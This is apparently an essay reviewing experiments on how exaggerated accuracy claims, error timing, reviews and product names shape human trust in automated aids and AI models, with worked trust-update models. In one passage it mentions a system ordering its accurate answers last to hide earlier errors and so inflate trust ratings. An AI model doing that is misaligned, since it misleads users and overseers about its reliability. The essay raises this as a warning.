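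An error on an easy case also suggests to users that the aid will do worse on harder ones. This is usually a fair inference about people, since someone who cannot add is unlikely to be good at calculus. It is much less reliable for AI models, whose abilities often don't match human ideas of difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions its user finds easy and 95% of those the user finds hard. If the user can judge only the easy answers and assumes the hard ones are worse, he will underestimate the model's accuracy by more than 15 points on the hard questions, where it would be most useful.

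If a model is almost perfect on everything its users can check but weak on the rest, it will seem as good as its maker says, and users may not notice the overclaim. An embarrassing mistake on a simple question may reduce their trust in the maker more than it should, but it at least gives them a reason to look further.

### Early failures and late ones

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people supervising a simulated process with an aid that identified faults. They varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed and whether the failure was its first or second. Failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than correct recommendations did, so a long record of good performance may protect trust in a system less than one might expect when it fails.

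Sanchez varied the timing of errors more directly, with 60 younger and 60 older adults who had never driven farm vehicles. The deer alarm was right in 95.4% of the hour's 240 periods and made 11 errors. Depending on the participant, these fell in the first half hour, in the second, or throughout. Trust at the end was lowest among people who experienced the errors in the second half hour. Older adults in this group also gave lower estimates of the alarm's reliability, while younger adults trusted it less without believing that it had been wrong more often.

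Sanchez suggested either that recent errors weigh more or that half an hour of perfect performance had raised expectations that the errors then disappointed. The second explanation has some support, because participants checked the alarm noticeably more after the first error when it followed the perfect half hour, but not clearly more when errors came early. However, they had already seen the alarm make errors in a practice session, where it detected eight objects, missed one and gave one false alarm. This may be why many participants were already checking it in the first minute, which suggests they did not believe it was perfect.

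The late-error group also rated its trust about two minutes after the last error, whereas the early-error group did so after half an hour without errors. The early group may have lost just as much trust and then regained it before the rating.

A more recent experiment has the same difficulty. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 14 AI-labeled images to 364 people in the role of either military operators or social media moderators. The AI made one error or none, and participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

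| When the error came | Severe error | Mild error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A severe error reduced trust most when it came last, while a mild one had almost no effect at any point. Some of the difference by timing may be due to chance, though. The two groups in the last row saw no error and had no obvious reason to differ, yet their averages are 0.14 apart, more than half the 0.26 difference between a severe error at the start and one at the end. In the military setting, where the effect was concentrated, a severe final error led to significantly lower trust than a mild error or none, but Freel and colleagues report no significant difference from a severe error at the start.

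Studies of robots conflict on whether early or late errors reduce trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an earlier failure, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that drops in a robot's reliability changed both people's trust and when they switched between its modes of autonomy. Trust was tied more closely to people's own actions than to the robot's performance, which is a further reason results from one task may not carry over to another.

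Part of the conflict is probably due to when researchers ask about trust. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues objected that a rating taken after the session hides changes during it and favours whatever people remember best. They tracked trust while people worked with a robot and found that ratings at the end had concealed the loss of trust from early failures.

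Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant shows how the same process can make either an early or a late failure look worse. One example is a session of ten trials in which trust starts at 9.1 and the largest fault occurs once, with the same brief fall in performance as before.

| | Trust at the end | Average loss per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fault on trial 1 | 9.1 | 0.64 |
| Fault on trial 10 | 4.9 | 0.42 |

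A questionnaire at the end would make the late fault look far worse than the early one. A running record would make the early fault look worse, because trust would stay low for longer. The equation gives no special weight to recent errors or first impressions, so neither result would be evidence of bias. Under the same equation, a company could raise its ratings by asking for them after a run of easy successes. Freel and colleagues warn of a related trick, in which a system puts its accurate answers last to hide earlier errors.

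People also learn from errors what to look for. In Sanchez's experiments, each participant saw ten errors of one kind, either missed deer or false alarms, and then one of the other kind. People caught 54% of the familiar errors but only 12% of the unfamiliar ones. Those used to false alarms checked when the alarm sounded and relaxed when it was silent, even though that was when it could miss a deer. After early failures, people may therefore keep watching for the old mistakes and be unprepared for new ones that an improved system makes.

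### Expectations without a false claim

Researchers in this period mostly measured or assumed people's expectations, and rarely raised them with a false claim. Sanchez accurately called the deer alarm "very reliable, but not perfect", and Dzindolet and colleagues warned students that the detector could be wrong. When the aids failed, people were disappointed because of their own assumptions and had no reason to think that anyone had misled them.

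If people already expect a system to be nearly perfect, an exaggerated claim may raise their expectations little. A student who expects 93% accuracy can raise that estimate by at most seven points, but would lower it by 18 if they believed an honest figure of 75%. Silence about a system's limits could then mislead people almost as much as exaggeration. But a broken promise may reduce trust more than a mistaken assumption does. In 2009, some researchers began running experiments that changed only the claim.

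## 2009–2020: experiments that changed only what people were told

In these experiments, everyone used the same system and only the introduction differed, so any later difference in trust must come from the introduction or from chance. They are the most direct tests of an overclaim, but their results conflict. In some, an inflated claim made little difference after a day or even half an hour. In another, trust in an oversold cruise control fell over six weeks without recovering.

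### An aid expected to make "no performance errors"

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, first measured how far a description can shift expectations. They asked 53 students how often automated systems work as intended, and the answers averaged about 89%. Ten minutes later, the students heard either a favourable or an unfavourable description of a warehouse management system. The favourable one raised the average expectation by five points, to 95%, and the unfavourable one lowered it by almost 16, to 72%.

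In the main experiment, 60 younger and 60 older adults spent 80 minutes running the warehouse's loading dock on a computer. An automated aid signalled when a truck was full, while the participants matched barcodes on incoming packages. They could check the aid by looking into the truck, but this hid the barcodes.

Mayer and colleagues introduced the aid in three ways. One group heard that it was a proven product that would work "at a high level with no performance errors". Another heard that it was an untested prototype that would make some errors. A third group heard that it was very reliable but could make errors, and learned what misses and false alarms are. For all three groups, the aid was right 90% of the time in the first hour and 60% in the last 20 minutes.

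In the first 20 minutes, younger adults who had been told the aid was a proven product relied on it for 58% of the trucks, compared with 40.5% for those told it was a prototype. The gap persisted even as the aid made errors, but it was no longer statistically significant after the first 20 minutes. Mayer and colleagues concluded that such effects may last only 20 to 30 minutes. Among older adults, the gap was only about five points even at the start.

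But the effect on younger adults may have shrunk without disappearing. In the second 20 minutes, those told the aid was a proven product still followed 62% of its alerts, and those told it was a prototype followed 47%. With 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the true gap could be anywhere from about −5 to +36 points.

Once the aid began to fail on four trucks in ten, people who had expected no errors did not use it significantly less than the others. A broken promise might have made them abandon it faster, but they had already seen it make errors for an hour, so they knew by then that the promise was false.

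The people who had learned about misses and false alarms had about the same expectations of the aid's performance as those who had heard about a proven product, but the younger adults among them relied on it for only 35% of the trucks. Mayer and colleagues suggested that knowing what an error looks like made errors easier to recognise and remember. Information about the kinds of error may therefore affect how often people check a system even if it doesn't change how many errors they expect.

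An earlier trial with a tractor's collision alarm produced a much larger difference in checking. Over half an hour, people who heard the alarm praised checked it twice on average, and people told it was a prototype checked it 31 times. Only five people remained in each of these groups after simulator failures and the removal of two outliers, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### An inflated percentage

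In their 2016 experiments, *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people a reliability figure for an aid instead of general praise. The aid was 75% reliable, but people at first believed whichever figure they had heard. The effect of the inflated 90% figure wore off after a day, while the effect of the understated 60% figure did not. People's use of the aid generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

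The low figure may have lasted longer than the high one because people tend to underestimate imperfect automation whatever they have heard about it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) links this tendency to the disproportionate impression that errors make. For example, if each error counted as one and a half errors in memory, an aid with 75 correct answers and 25 errors in 100 trials would seem about 67% reliable. If people's final estimate gave one third of the weight to the original claim and two thirds to this impression, those who heard 90% would arrive at 74% and those who heard 60% at 64%.

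In that case, people who heard the exaggeration would look well calibrated only because two mistakes cancelled out. People who heard the honest figure would end up at 69%, further from the truth. This would be a poor argument for exaggerating, because the right amount of exaggeration would depend on how strongly each person reacts to errors.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested inflated percentages on a larger scale. Its 1,994 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again, and could revise each prediction after seeing a model's. Four groups were each told a different figure for the model's accuracy on earlier data (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%), and a fifth was told none. After 20 of the 40 predictions, everyone saw that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

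The accuracy figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that reached them on earlier data, and had chosen cases on which all four made the same predictions. A company can mislead buyers in much the same way by truthfully reporting a test score that its product does not match in use.

The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback screen and 1.4% after it. For self-reported trust, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. A single screen may therefore have removed more than three quarters of the effect, but nobody completed both halves of the experiment without it, so practice could account for some of the decline.

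Even after both groups had seen the model achieve 80% accuracy, people who had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate still switched to its answer slightly more often than people who had been told 60%. A maker who cares only about use might therefore gain slightly more of it by overstating accuracy, even after customers have learned the true figure.

The gain from claiming higher accuracy may depend on how badly the system performs. In a follow-up experiment with 757 people, claiming 90% accuracy rather than 60% no longer made a significant difference once people had seen the model score only 55%, but it still did when they had seen it score 100%. In a further experiment with 1,042 people, a wider gap between the claims (50% and 90%) still had an effect after people had seen a score of 55%.

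Yin and colleagues also looked at why people changed their minds. People seemed to trust the model more if it had scored better than they had, unless its score fell far short of its stated accuracy. This suggests that overclaiming reduces trust, but the analysis was exploratory rather than planned in advance.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that people trusted a model more when they were told it was 50% accurate than when they were told no figure, even though a model with that accuracy may be no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. The extra trust almost vanished when the researchers explained the figure as a number of right answers out of a total. Yin and colleagues did not see the same effect. In their study, people who were told no figure behaved much like those who were told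 60% or 70%.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's stated accuracy but did not necessarily help them rely on the system more appropriately.

### Limits left out of the description

People told a figure of 90% at least know that the system sometimes fails. Makers can also overclaim by describing what a system does well and leaving out the situations it cannot handle. Beggiato and Krems tested such an omission with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the car ahead. The system's sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

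Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that three matched groups of 17 people drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. One group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third read an overcritical description that added problems that never occurred.

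Trust rose steadily among the drivers with the correct description, and it also rose, from a lower starting point, among those with the overcritical one. Drivers with the idealised description trusted the system slightly more at first, but their trust then fell steadily and did not recover. All three groups drove with the same system on the same road, and its failures lowered trust only among drivers who had not known they could happen, so the failures alone cannot explain the decline.

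Beggiato also measured how alert the drivers were by giving them a visual task to do while driving. A driver who expected trouble would do less of it. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a risky situation arose. Drivers given the idealised description cut back in those situations only on later drives, after they had met the problem once. Their understanding of the system also became more like that of the correctly informed drivers.

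The misled drivers soon learned what the system could not do, and one surprise was enough to teach them when to watch it. After that, the omission mainly harmed their trust, which kept falling. This could still matter for safety if drivers turn off a system that would have helped them. With three drives and 17 people per group, the experiment cannot show whether trust would have recovered over a longer time.

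Other research also suggests that people are more forgiving of a system's failures when they know in advance that it can fail. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu in which an automated system's errors reduced pilots' reliance on it less if they already knew it was imperfect.

Advance information may prevent a brief dip in trust after a single malfunction. German researchers had 47 people ride in a simulated automated car and rate their trust from 1 to 7 at regular intervals. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned once and went into a safe mode.

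| | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little advance information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Full advance information (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

The fully informed people had learned that reflections could interfere with the sensors and had also experienced a malfunction in practice, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the practice. The warning did not significantly lower trust before the drive, which is encouraging for makers who fear that candour will put customers off.

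Unlike the drivers given the idealised description of cruise control, even the people given little information regained their trust quickly. They had experienced one harmless malfunction, had at least been told that the car would switch to a safe mode if something went wrong, and had not been given a description that left out the problems.

People forget limits that they are warned about but do not experience. Beggiato's drivers who were given the overcritical description began to forget the invented problems and were already less alert to them on the second drive. Beggiato also had 15 people read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drive a real car with cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and they too tended to forget real limits that they had not met. Drivers may therefore have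 forgotten an accurate warning by the time a rare failure occurs. Beggiato recommended that cars remind drivers of the limits from time to time.

### Harm before people find out

Even a claim that people would soon see through can do harm while they believe it. In 2018, researchers gave 40 people an introduction to an automated car meant to either promote or lower their trust, then put them through a 17-minute highway drive in which they had to take control at one point to avoid an obstacle. People given the trust-promoting introduction took control 1,154 milliseconds later on average, in which time a car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, and none of the others did.

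Drivers in the trust-promoting group had also spent less time looking at the road and more time on another task, which probably explains the delay. If the two groups were equally large, all six collisions would occur in the trust-promoting group by chance in only about 1 in 100 experiments. However, because no drivers received a neutral introduction, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the praise from that of the caution the other group heard.

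Practice with a system that never fails can mislead people in a similar way. Mayer and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Chappell in which some participants used a perfect version of an automated system the day before they used one that was 90% reliable. They were less likely to detect its first failures than participants who were new to the system. A company can create the same expectation by demonstrating only tasks its product does well.

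Such results make Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments less reassuring. Their participants had a day to correct an inflated expectation, but a driver who meets an obstacle in the first 15 minutes doesn't have that long. Even if an overclaim affects trust only briefly, the average harm can be large if early mistakes are serious enough.

### Reviews, labels and product names

People also form expectations from what other customers tell them. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Half had read enthusiastic customer reviews of the robot and half disappointed ones. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip and a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not.

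The robot worked for three weeks and then failed on three days in a row. By then most people were checking less than they had at the start, and the imaginary cat died in 58% of cases. The reviews did not significantly affect how often people checked or whether the cat survived.

Good reviews raised people's trust in the robot at first but lowered it after the robot failed. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had read good reviews started at 5.3 and the others at 4.7. The difference disappeared over the weeks while the robot worked. After it failed, trust was 2.98 among people who had read good reviews and 3.87 among the others. If the researchers had stopped after three weeks, they would have concluded that the reviews no longer mattered.

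Higher expectations alone do not seem to explain the deeper fall in trust. Half of the participants had also seen a video of the robot preparing food successfully, and the other half a video of it failing. The videos affected initial trust far more than the reviews did (6.5 against 3.5), but they made no significant difference after the failures. If high expectations were enough to cause a deeper fall, the successful video should have caused one too. People may have felt misled by the reviews, but Ullrich and colleagues did not test this. The final difference could also be partly due to chance, since it was one of five comparisons over time.

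In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020), people planned a holiday with what they believed was a chatbot but was actually a trained human operator. Some heard that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", others on a "toddler". People who had heard a description suggesting low competence rated the bot better after using it, and were more willing to use it again, than those who had heard one suggesting high competence.

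Someone can be pleasantly surprised by a system and still underestimate how often it is right, so this result may not contradict Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who found that an understated figure kept people's estimates too low. Expectations of the bot's usability were 2.99 out of 5 among people who had heard no description. Descriptions that suggested high competence raised them only to 3.10, while descriptions that suggested low competence reduced them to 2.41. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for the benefits of understating a bot's competence than for the harm of overstating it.

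A one-word label can affect how much people rely on an automated aid, at least for a while. Mayer and colleagues report a 2007 experiment in which Madhavan and Wiegmann called the same luggage-screening aid either an "expert" or a "novice". When the aid was 70% reliable, people followed the "expert" more at first, but relied on it less after seeing its errors. When it was 90% reliable, the label made no difference.

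The names of driver-assistance products raise the same problem on public roads. Ullrich and colleagues discuss Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time controlled steering and speed but required the driver to be ready to take over at any moment. After a 2016 crash in Florida, much of the public debate was about drivers' expectations, and critics argued that the name could lead drivers to think they did not need to watch the road. In China, a driver who hit a parked car said Tesla's promotion had made him believe he had bought a self-driving car. Other customers there said sellers had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do.

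Researchers cannot tell from these accounts how much the name contributed, because the drivers may also have seen the demonstrations, watched videos of people playing games at the wheel, or driven for hours without trouble. To isolate the effect of the name, they would have to give drivers the same car and the same instructions, change only the name, and compare how often the drivers look away from the road.

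An ambitious name can also make people react less harshly to a failure. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) reports three studies in which people responded more favourably after an error if they had been told that the system was "AI" than if they had been told that it was "algorithmic". Candrian and Scherer explain that people expect AI to learn and therefore see its errors as less permanent. If the system does not learn, the name can mislead people before the failure about what the system can do, and afterwards about whether the failure will happen again.

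### Why a wrong percentage faded and a hidden limit did not

The conflict between Barg-Walkow and Rogers's results and Beggiato's is easier to understand when their methods are compared with those of Yin and Ullrich and their colleagues.

| Experiment | The favourable claim | How people found out | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | 90% reliable, in fact 75% | Frequent errors over several days | No overestimate after the first day |
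| Yin and colleagues | 90% or 95% accurate, observed at 80% | One screen with the model's score | Slightly more reliance |
| Beggiato | No mention of known problems | Unexpected failures while driving | Falling trust, despite better understanding |
| Ullrich and colleagues | Enthusiastic reviews | Three failures after three good weeks | Lower trust right after the failures |

The experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the idea that feedback weakens the influence of a false figure. People who see one error in every four cases have far more evidence about a system than drivers who meet an occasional problem. Rare failures can therefore explain why an overclaim takes a long time to discover, but not why trust kept falling among Beggiato's drivers, who became more alert after the first encounter and so had already learned what they needed to know.

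The researchers also measured different things. Barg-Walkow and Rogers asked how reliable people thought the aid was, whereas Beggiato asked how much they trusted the cruise control. These can change differently, since Beggiato's drivers came to understand the system better while trusting it less. If the experiment had measured only their understanding, it would have found no lasting harm from the idealised description.

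Still, the choice of measure probably doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the model, and the effect of the stated figure on those ratings almost disappeared too. They asked about both halves of the experiment at the end, so people may have misremembered their earlier trust. But the effect of a wrong percentage seems to fade for feelings of trust as well as for estimates of reliability.

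The content of the claim probably matters too. Someone who hears that an aid is 90% reliable expects one error in ten cases, so two or three are more than expected but not strange. A driver who knows of no limits has no reason to expect a failure at all. Knowing the limits also makes vigilance easier. If a cruise control fails in 20 out of 1,000 situations, all of them sharp bends, a driver who knows only that it is 98% reliable must watch all 1,000 to catch every failure, while one who knows about the bends can concentrate on those.

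The warehouse experiment gives this explanation some indirect support, because people who had learned about misses and false alarms relied on the aid less even though their expectations were high. But they also had not heard that the aid would make no errors, so their lower reliance may not have been due only to what they had learned about the kinds of error.

Drivers may also resent an omission more than a wrong number because it looks like concealment, and candour may increase their trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a 2021 experiment with a target-recognition aid, people who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not, whether the rate was high or low. Some of the trust among Beggiato's correctly informed drivers could therefore have been a response to the disclosure itself. Nobody in these experiments asked people whether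 they felt deceived, so the role of resentment is untested.

The stakes also differed. A participant loses a few points when an aid errs in a laboratory, while a car that fails to slow down is frightening even in a simulator. Yin and colleagues found that paying people ten cents for each correct prediction made no difference, but that is little evidence about the effect of danger.

A direct test would give four groups of drivers the same car. Two groups would hear its true reliability figure, and two would hear an inflated one. One group in each pair would also receive a list of the situations the car cannot handle. If hidden limits cause the lasting damage, trust should keep falling in both groups without the list, even the one that heard the true figure. If any broken promise causes the damage, trust should also fall among drivers who received the list with an inflated figure.

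## 2017–2026: how much faster trust falls than it rises, and whether it follows improvement

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He was writing about public trust in the people who manage risky technologies such as nuclear power. If the principle also applies to machines, a maker whose product falls short of its claims will need many successes to make up for a few failures, even after fixing the product.

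Poortinga and Pidgeon objected in 2004 that prior attitudes shape these reactions. People who dislike a technology tend to give more weight to bad news about it, and people who favour it to good news, so a mostly hostile public will seem to react more strongly to bad news in general. By this reasoning, people who believe an overclaim should excuse the first few errors, because the claim has given them a favourable attitude. The research on high expectations suggests instead that unexpected errors count for more.

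Slovic, Poortinga and Pidgeon relied on what people said about news events. Since 2017, researchers have tested the principle with automated aids by asking people to rate their trust after each success and failure.

### What one failure costs

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each. The participants then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. Next, they saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to pick the one in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, they answered alone, saw a program's recommendation, answered again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100. The program was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Participants knew only that it was imperfect.

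| First answer | Program's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people were right both times, correct advice raised their trust by 1.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7. When they were wrong both times, trust rose by 1.6 points after correct advice and fell by 4.2 after wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered trust roughly three times as much as correct advice raised it.

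Failures also lowered trust more when they did harm. Among people whose first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it. An overclaim could therefore lower trust even if nobody feels deceived, because people who believe it follow wrong advice more often and so experience more of the failures that reduce trust most.

The program's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of individual changes in trust. It did affect trust at the end of the session, because a less reliable program fails more often. Final trust averaged 57 for the 70% reliable program, 74 for the 80% one and 82 for the 90% one.

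These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a program must be to keep people's trust. Trust holds steady when the gains from successes make up for the losses from failures:

break-even reliability = loss per failure ÷ (loss per failure + gain per success)

If trust falls by 3.7 after an error and rises by 1.2 after a correct answer, the program must be right 76% of the time for trust to hold steady. With a loss of 4.2 and a gain of 1.6, the break-even point is 72%. Below the break-even point, trust would keep falling even if the program were right most of the time. This may not be a bad thing, because Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that automation may make people perform worse when its reliability is below about 70%.

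Experts can react strongly to failures too. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed pharmacists checked whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription, with help from an AI that is normally right 98.5% of the time. The researchers chose pictures on which it was right only 79% of the time. On a 0–100 scale, a correct verdict from the AI changed trust by 2.98 points on average, and an incorrect one changed it by 15.80.

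Trust fell by about 18 points when the AI interrupted to object after a pharmacist had correctly accepted a bottle, and by about 16 when it showed the same kind of wrong verdict before the pharmacist had decided. The losses shrank by about 0.4 points with each further failure, so a tenth error reduced trust by nearly four points less than the first.

### How much of the imbalance is bias

People can react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes and still judge it fairly. Suppose a user estimates a program's reliability as the share of its answers that were right. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, his estimate is 80%. Another right answer would raise it to 9 in 11, or 82%, while a wrong one would lower it to 8 in 11, or 73%. Although he gives every answer the same weight, the wrong answer would change his estimate about four times as much because it is further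 from what he expected.

In the long run, a large imbalance is unavoidable. If trust stays at about the same level over many uses, the total losses must equal the total gains, which means that:

loss per failure ÷ gain per success = reliability ÷ (1 − reliability)

This ratio is 4 for a program that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, regardless of how the user thinks. The ratio of about three in Yang and colleagues' experiment is therefore no larger than an unbiased user would show at 80% reliability, the middle of the three levels they tested.

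The pharmacists' ratio of loss to gain was 5.3, higher than the 3.8 at which trust would hold steady with 79% accuracy. But these averages cannot describe every trial. With 79 gains of 2.98 points and 21 losses of 15.80, a pharmacist's trust would fall by almost 100 points in 100 trials, which is hardly possible on a scale that ends at 100. Kim and colleagues excluded extreme changes. If many of these were rebounds after an error, leaving them out would have exaggerated the imbalance.

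A better test of asymmetry is to improve one system and worsen another by the same amount, then compare how far trust moves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Yaniv and Kleinberger. Some people received advice that went from accurate to average, and others received advice that went from inaccurate to average. The first group reduced the weight they gave the advice by more than the second group increased it. If the two changes in quality were equally large, this is stronger evidence of asymmetry than a comparison of single successes and failures.

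### Advice that became worse and then better

In their own experiment, Love and colleagues followed the same 89 people as the recommendations they received became less accurate and then recovered. Participants estimated how much of a display of blue and orange pixels was blue, saw a recommendation, revised their estimate and then learned the true figure. The recommendations were at first within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. For the next 20 trials they could be up to 10 points off, and after that they were as accurate as before.

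The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

Someone who first says 46%, sees a recommendation of 50% and settles on 48% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.57 while the advice was accurate, 0.32 while it was poor, and 0.46 after it became accurate again. People regained a little over half of the reliance they had lost.

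By the last phase, people had become slightly better at the task and needed the advice a little less, but this does not explain the whole difference. The advice was just as good as in the first phase, yet their final estimates were worse, with an average error of 1.79 points instead of 1.58, so they would have done better to rely on it more.

Love and colleagues suggest one reason trust is lost quickly. People who trust an adviser expect its advice to be close to the truth, so a single recommendation that is far off contradicts their view of it, whereas people who distrust an adviser expect its advice to vary widely, so an accurate recommendation does not contradict theirs. They did not test this explanation. Their main result was that the most common way of using the advice was to take a weighted average of it and one's own estimate, however far apart the two were.

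The explanation fits the rapid loss of trust better than the incomplete recovery. In this experiment, a good recommendation was always within 1.5 points of the truth, and a poor one came that close only about 15% of the time. Three close recommendations in a row were therefore about 300 times as likely if the advice had improved than if it was still poor. A person who knew these figures and was 99% sure that the advice was still poor should have concluded after three close recommendations that it had probably improved. Yet the average weight people gave the advice remained low over a final phase of at least 25 trials. People may have learned that the advice could get worse without warning, in which case some lasting caution was reasonable.

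Most of the decline in the weight people gave the advice came after feedback had exposed its errors. On the first trial of the poor phase, before they had learned that the recommendation was wrong, they still gave it a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before.

### A model in which old failures keep their weight

In 2020 Guo and Yang proposed a model that predicts a person's trust from a system's successes and failures. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average of the curve is the predicted level of trust:

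trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a larger weight to *b*. As their total grows, each new event changes trust less, which matches the pharmacists' shrinking reactions. According to Yang and colleagues, the model predicts trust more accurately than earlier ones.

An example with invented weights shows what the model implies for an overclaim. Suppose a success counts 1, a failure counts 3, and a user starts with a at 9 and b at 1, a trust of 0.90, because they believe the maker. The program is right in 75 of its first 100 uses. This adds 75 to a and 3 × 25 = 75 to b, so trust falls to 84/160, or 0.53. The maker then improves the program, which is right in 95 of the next 100 uses, and trust rises to 179/270, or 0.66. A new user who starts with the same belief but uses only the improved program reaches 104/120, or 0.87, after 100 uses.

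| | Believed the claim (a = 9, b = 1) | Undecided (a = 5, b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 100 uses at 75% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 100 more uses at 95% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Newcomer after 100 uses at 95% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Because of the early failures, the long-term user would need about 630 uses of the improved program to reach a trust of 0.80, which the newcomer has already passed. But believing the claim at first, rather than being undecided, changes a user's trust by only about 0.01 after 200 uses.

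The claim would matter more if people believed it firmly. A user who starts with a = 90 and b = 10 also has a trust of 0.90, but it falls only to 0.66 after the first 100 uses and then rises to 0.72. In this model, believing an overclaim can therefore only leave trust higher than it would otherwise have been. The model cannot explain why the drivers who read Beggiato's idealised description, or the people who read good reviews of Ullrich's feeding robot, ended up with less trust than others who had used the same system.

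To explain that, the model needs another mechanism, such as giving failures more weight for people who believed the claim. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust fell about a third more after wrong advice when the advice led people who had been right into an error. If every failure counted 4 instead of 3 for a user who believed the claim, trust would be 0.45 after the first 100 uses and 0.60 after the second 100. That user would then trust the improved program less than someone who had been undecided. A feeling of betrayal could have the same effect, but these experiments did not include a false claim that might have caused one.

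### Estimates of an aid whose reliability changes

Old failures probably don't keep counting as much as recent ones over hundreds of uses. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, the effect of a single fault faded within a few trials. To study how people's estimates of reliability change, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) asked students to classify ships using an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct.

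In one experiment, the aid was right 90% of the time for some students and 60% for others during the first 40 ships. For the next 80 ships it was right 75% of the time for everyone, 15 points worse for one group and 15 points better for the other. Across this and two further experiments, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind and did not fully reach it. The aid's most recent answer strongly affected their estimates.

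*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines people's sensitivity to reliability separately from their calibration, a distinction that helps interpret such results. A student who raises her estimate from 60% to 70% when the aid improves to 75% is sensitive to the change, but her estimate is still five points too low.

In another experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, the students heard beforehand that the aid had been right 90% of the time. It was that reliable for the first 40 ships, but its reliability then fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships before returning to 90%. The figure was therefore accurate at first but too high during the drop. Because every student heard it, the experiment cannot show whether hearing it made the drop more damaging.

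A later reanalysis of the three experiments compared several models of how the 240 students had learned. One model gave all past answers equal weight, much like Guo and Yang's model but without the heavier weight for failures. It was the best description of fewer than one in ten students in any condition. A simple alternative, which gives more weight to recent answers, performed much better:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

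The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.05, each use closes on average 5% of the remaining gap between the accuracy a person expects and the aid's actual accuracy. A person who expects 75% from an aid that is now 95% accurate would close half of the 20-point gap in about 14 uses and 90% of it in about 45. The best model overall combined a slow estimate of this kind with a fast one, which took over when the two were far apart. People who learn this way would recognise a large improvement quickly.

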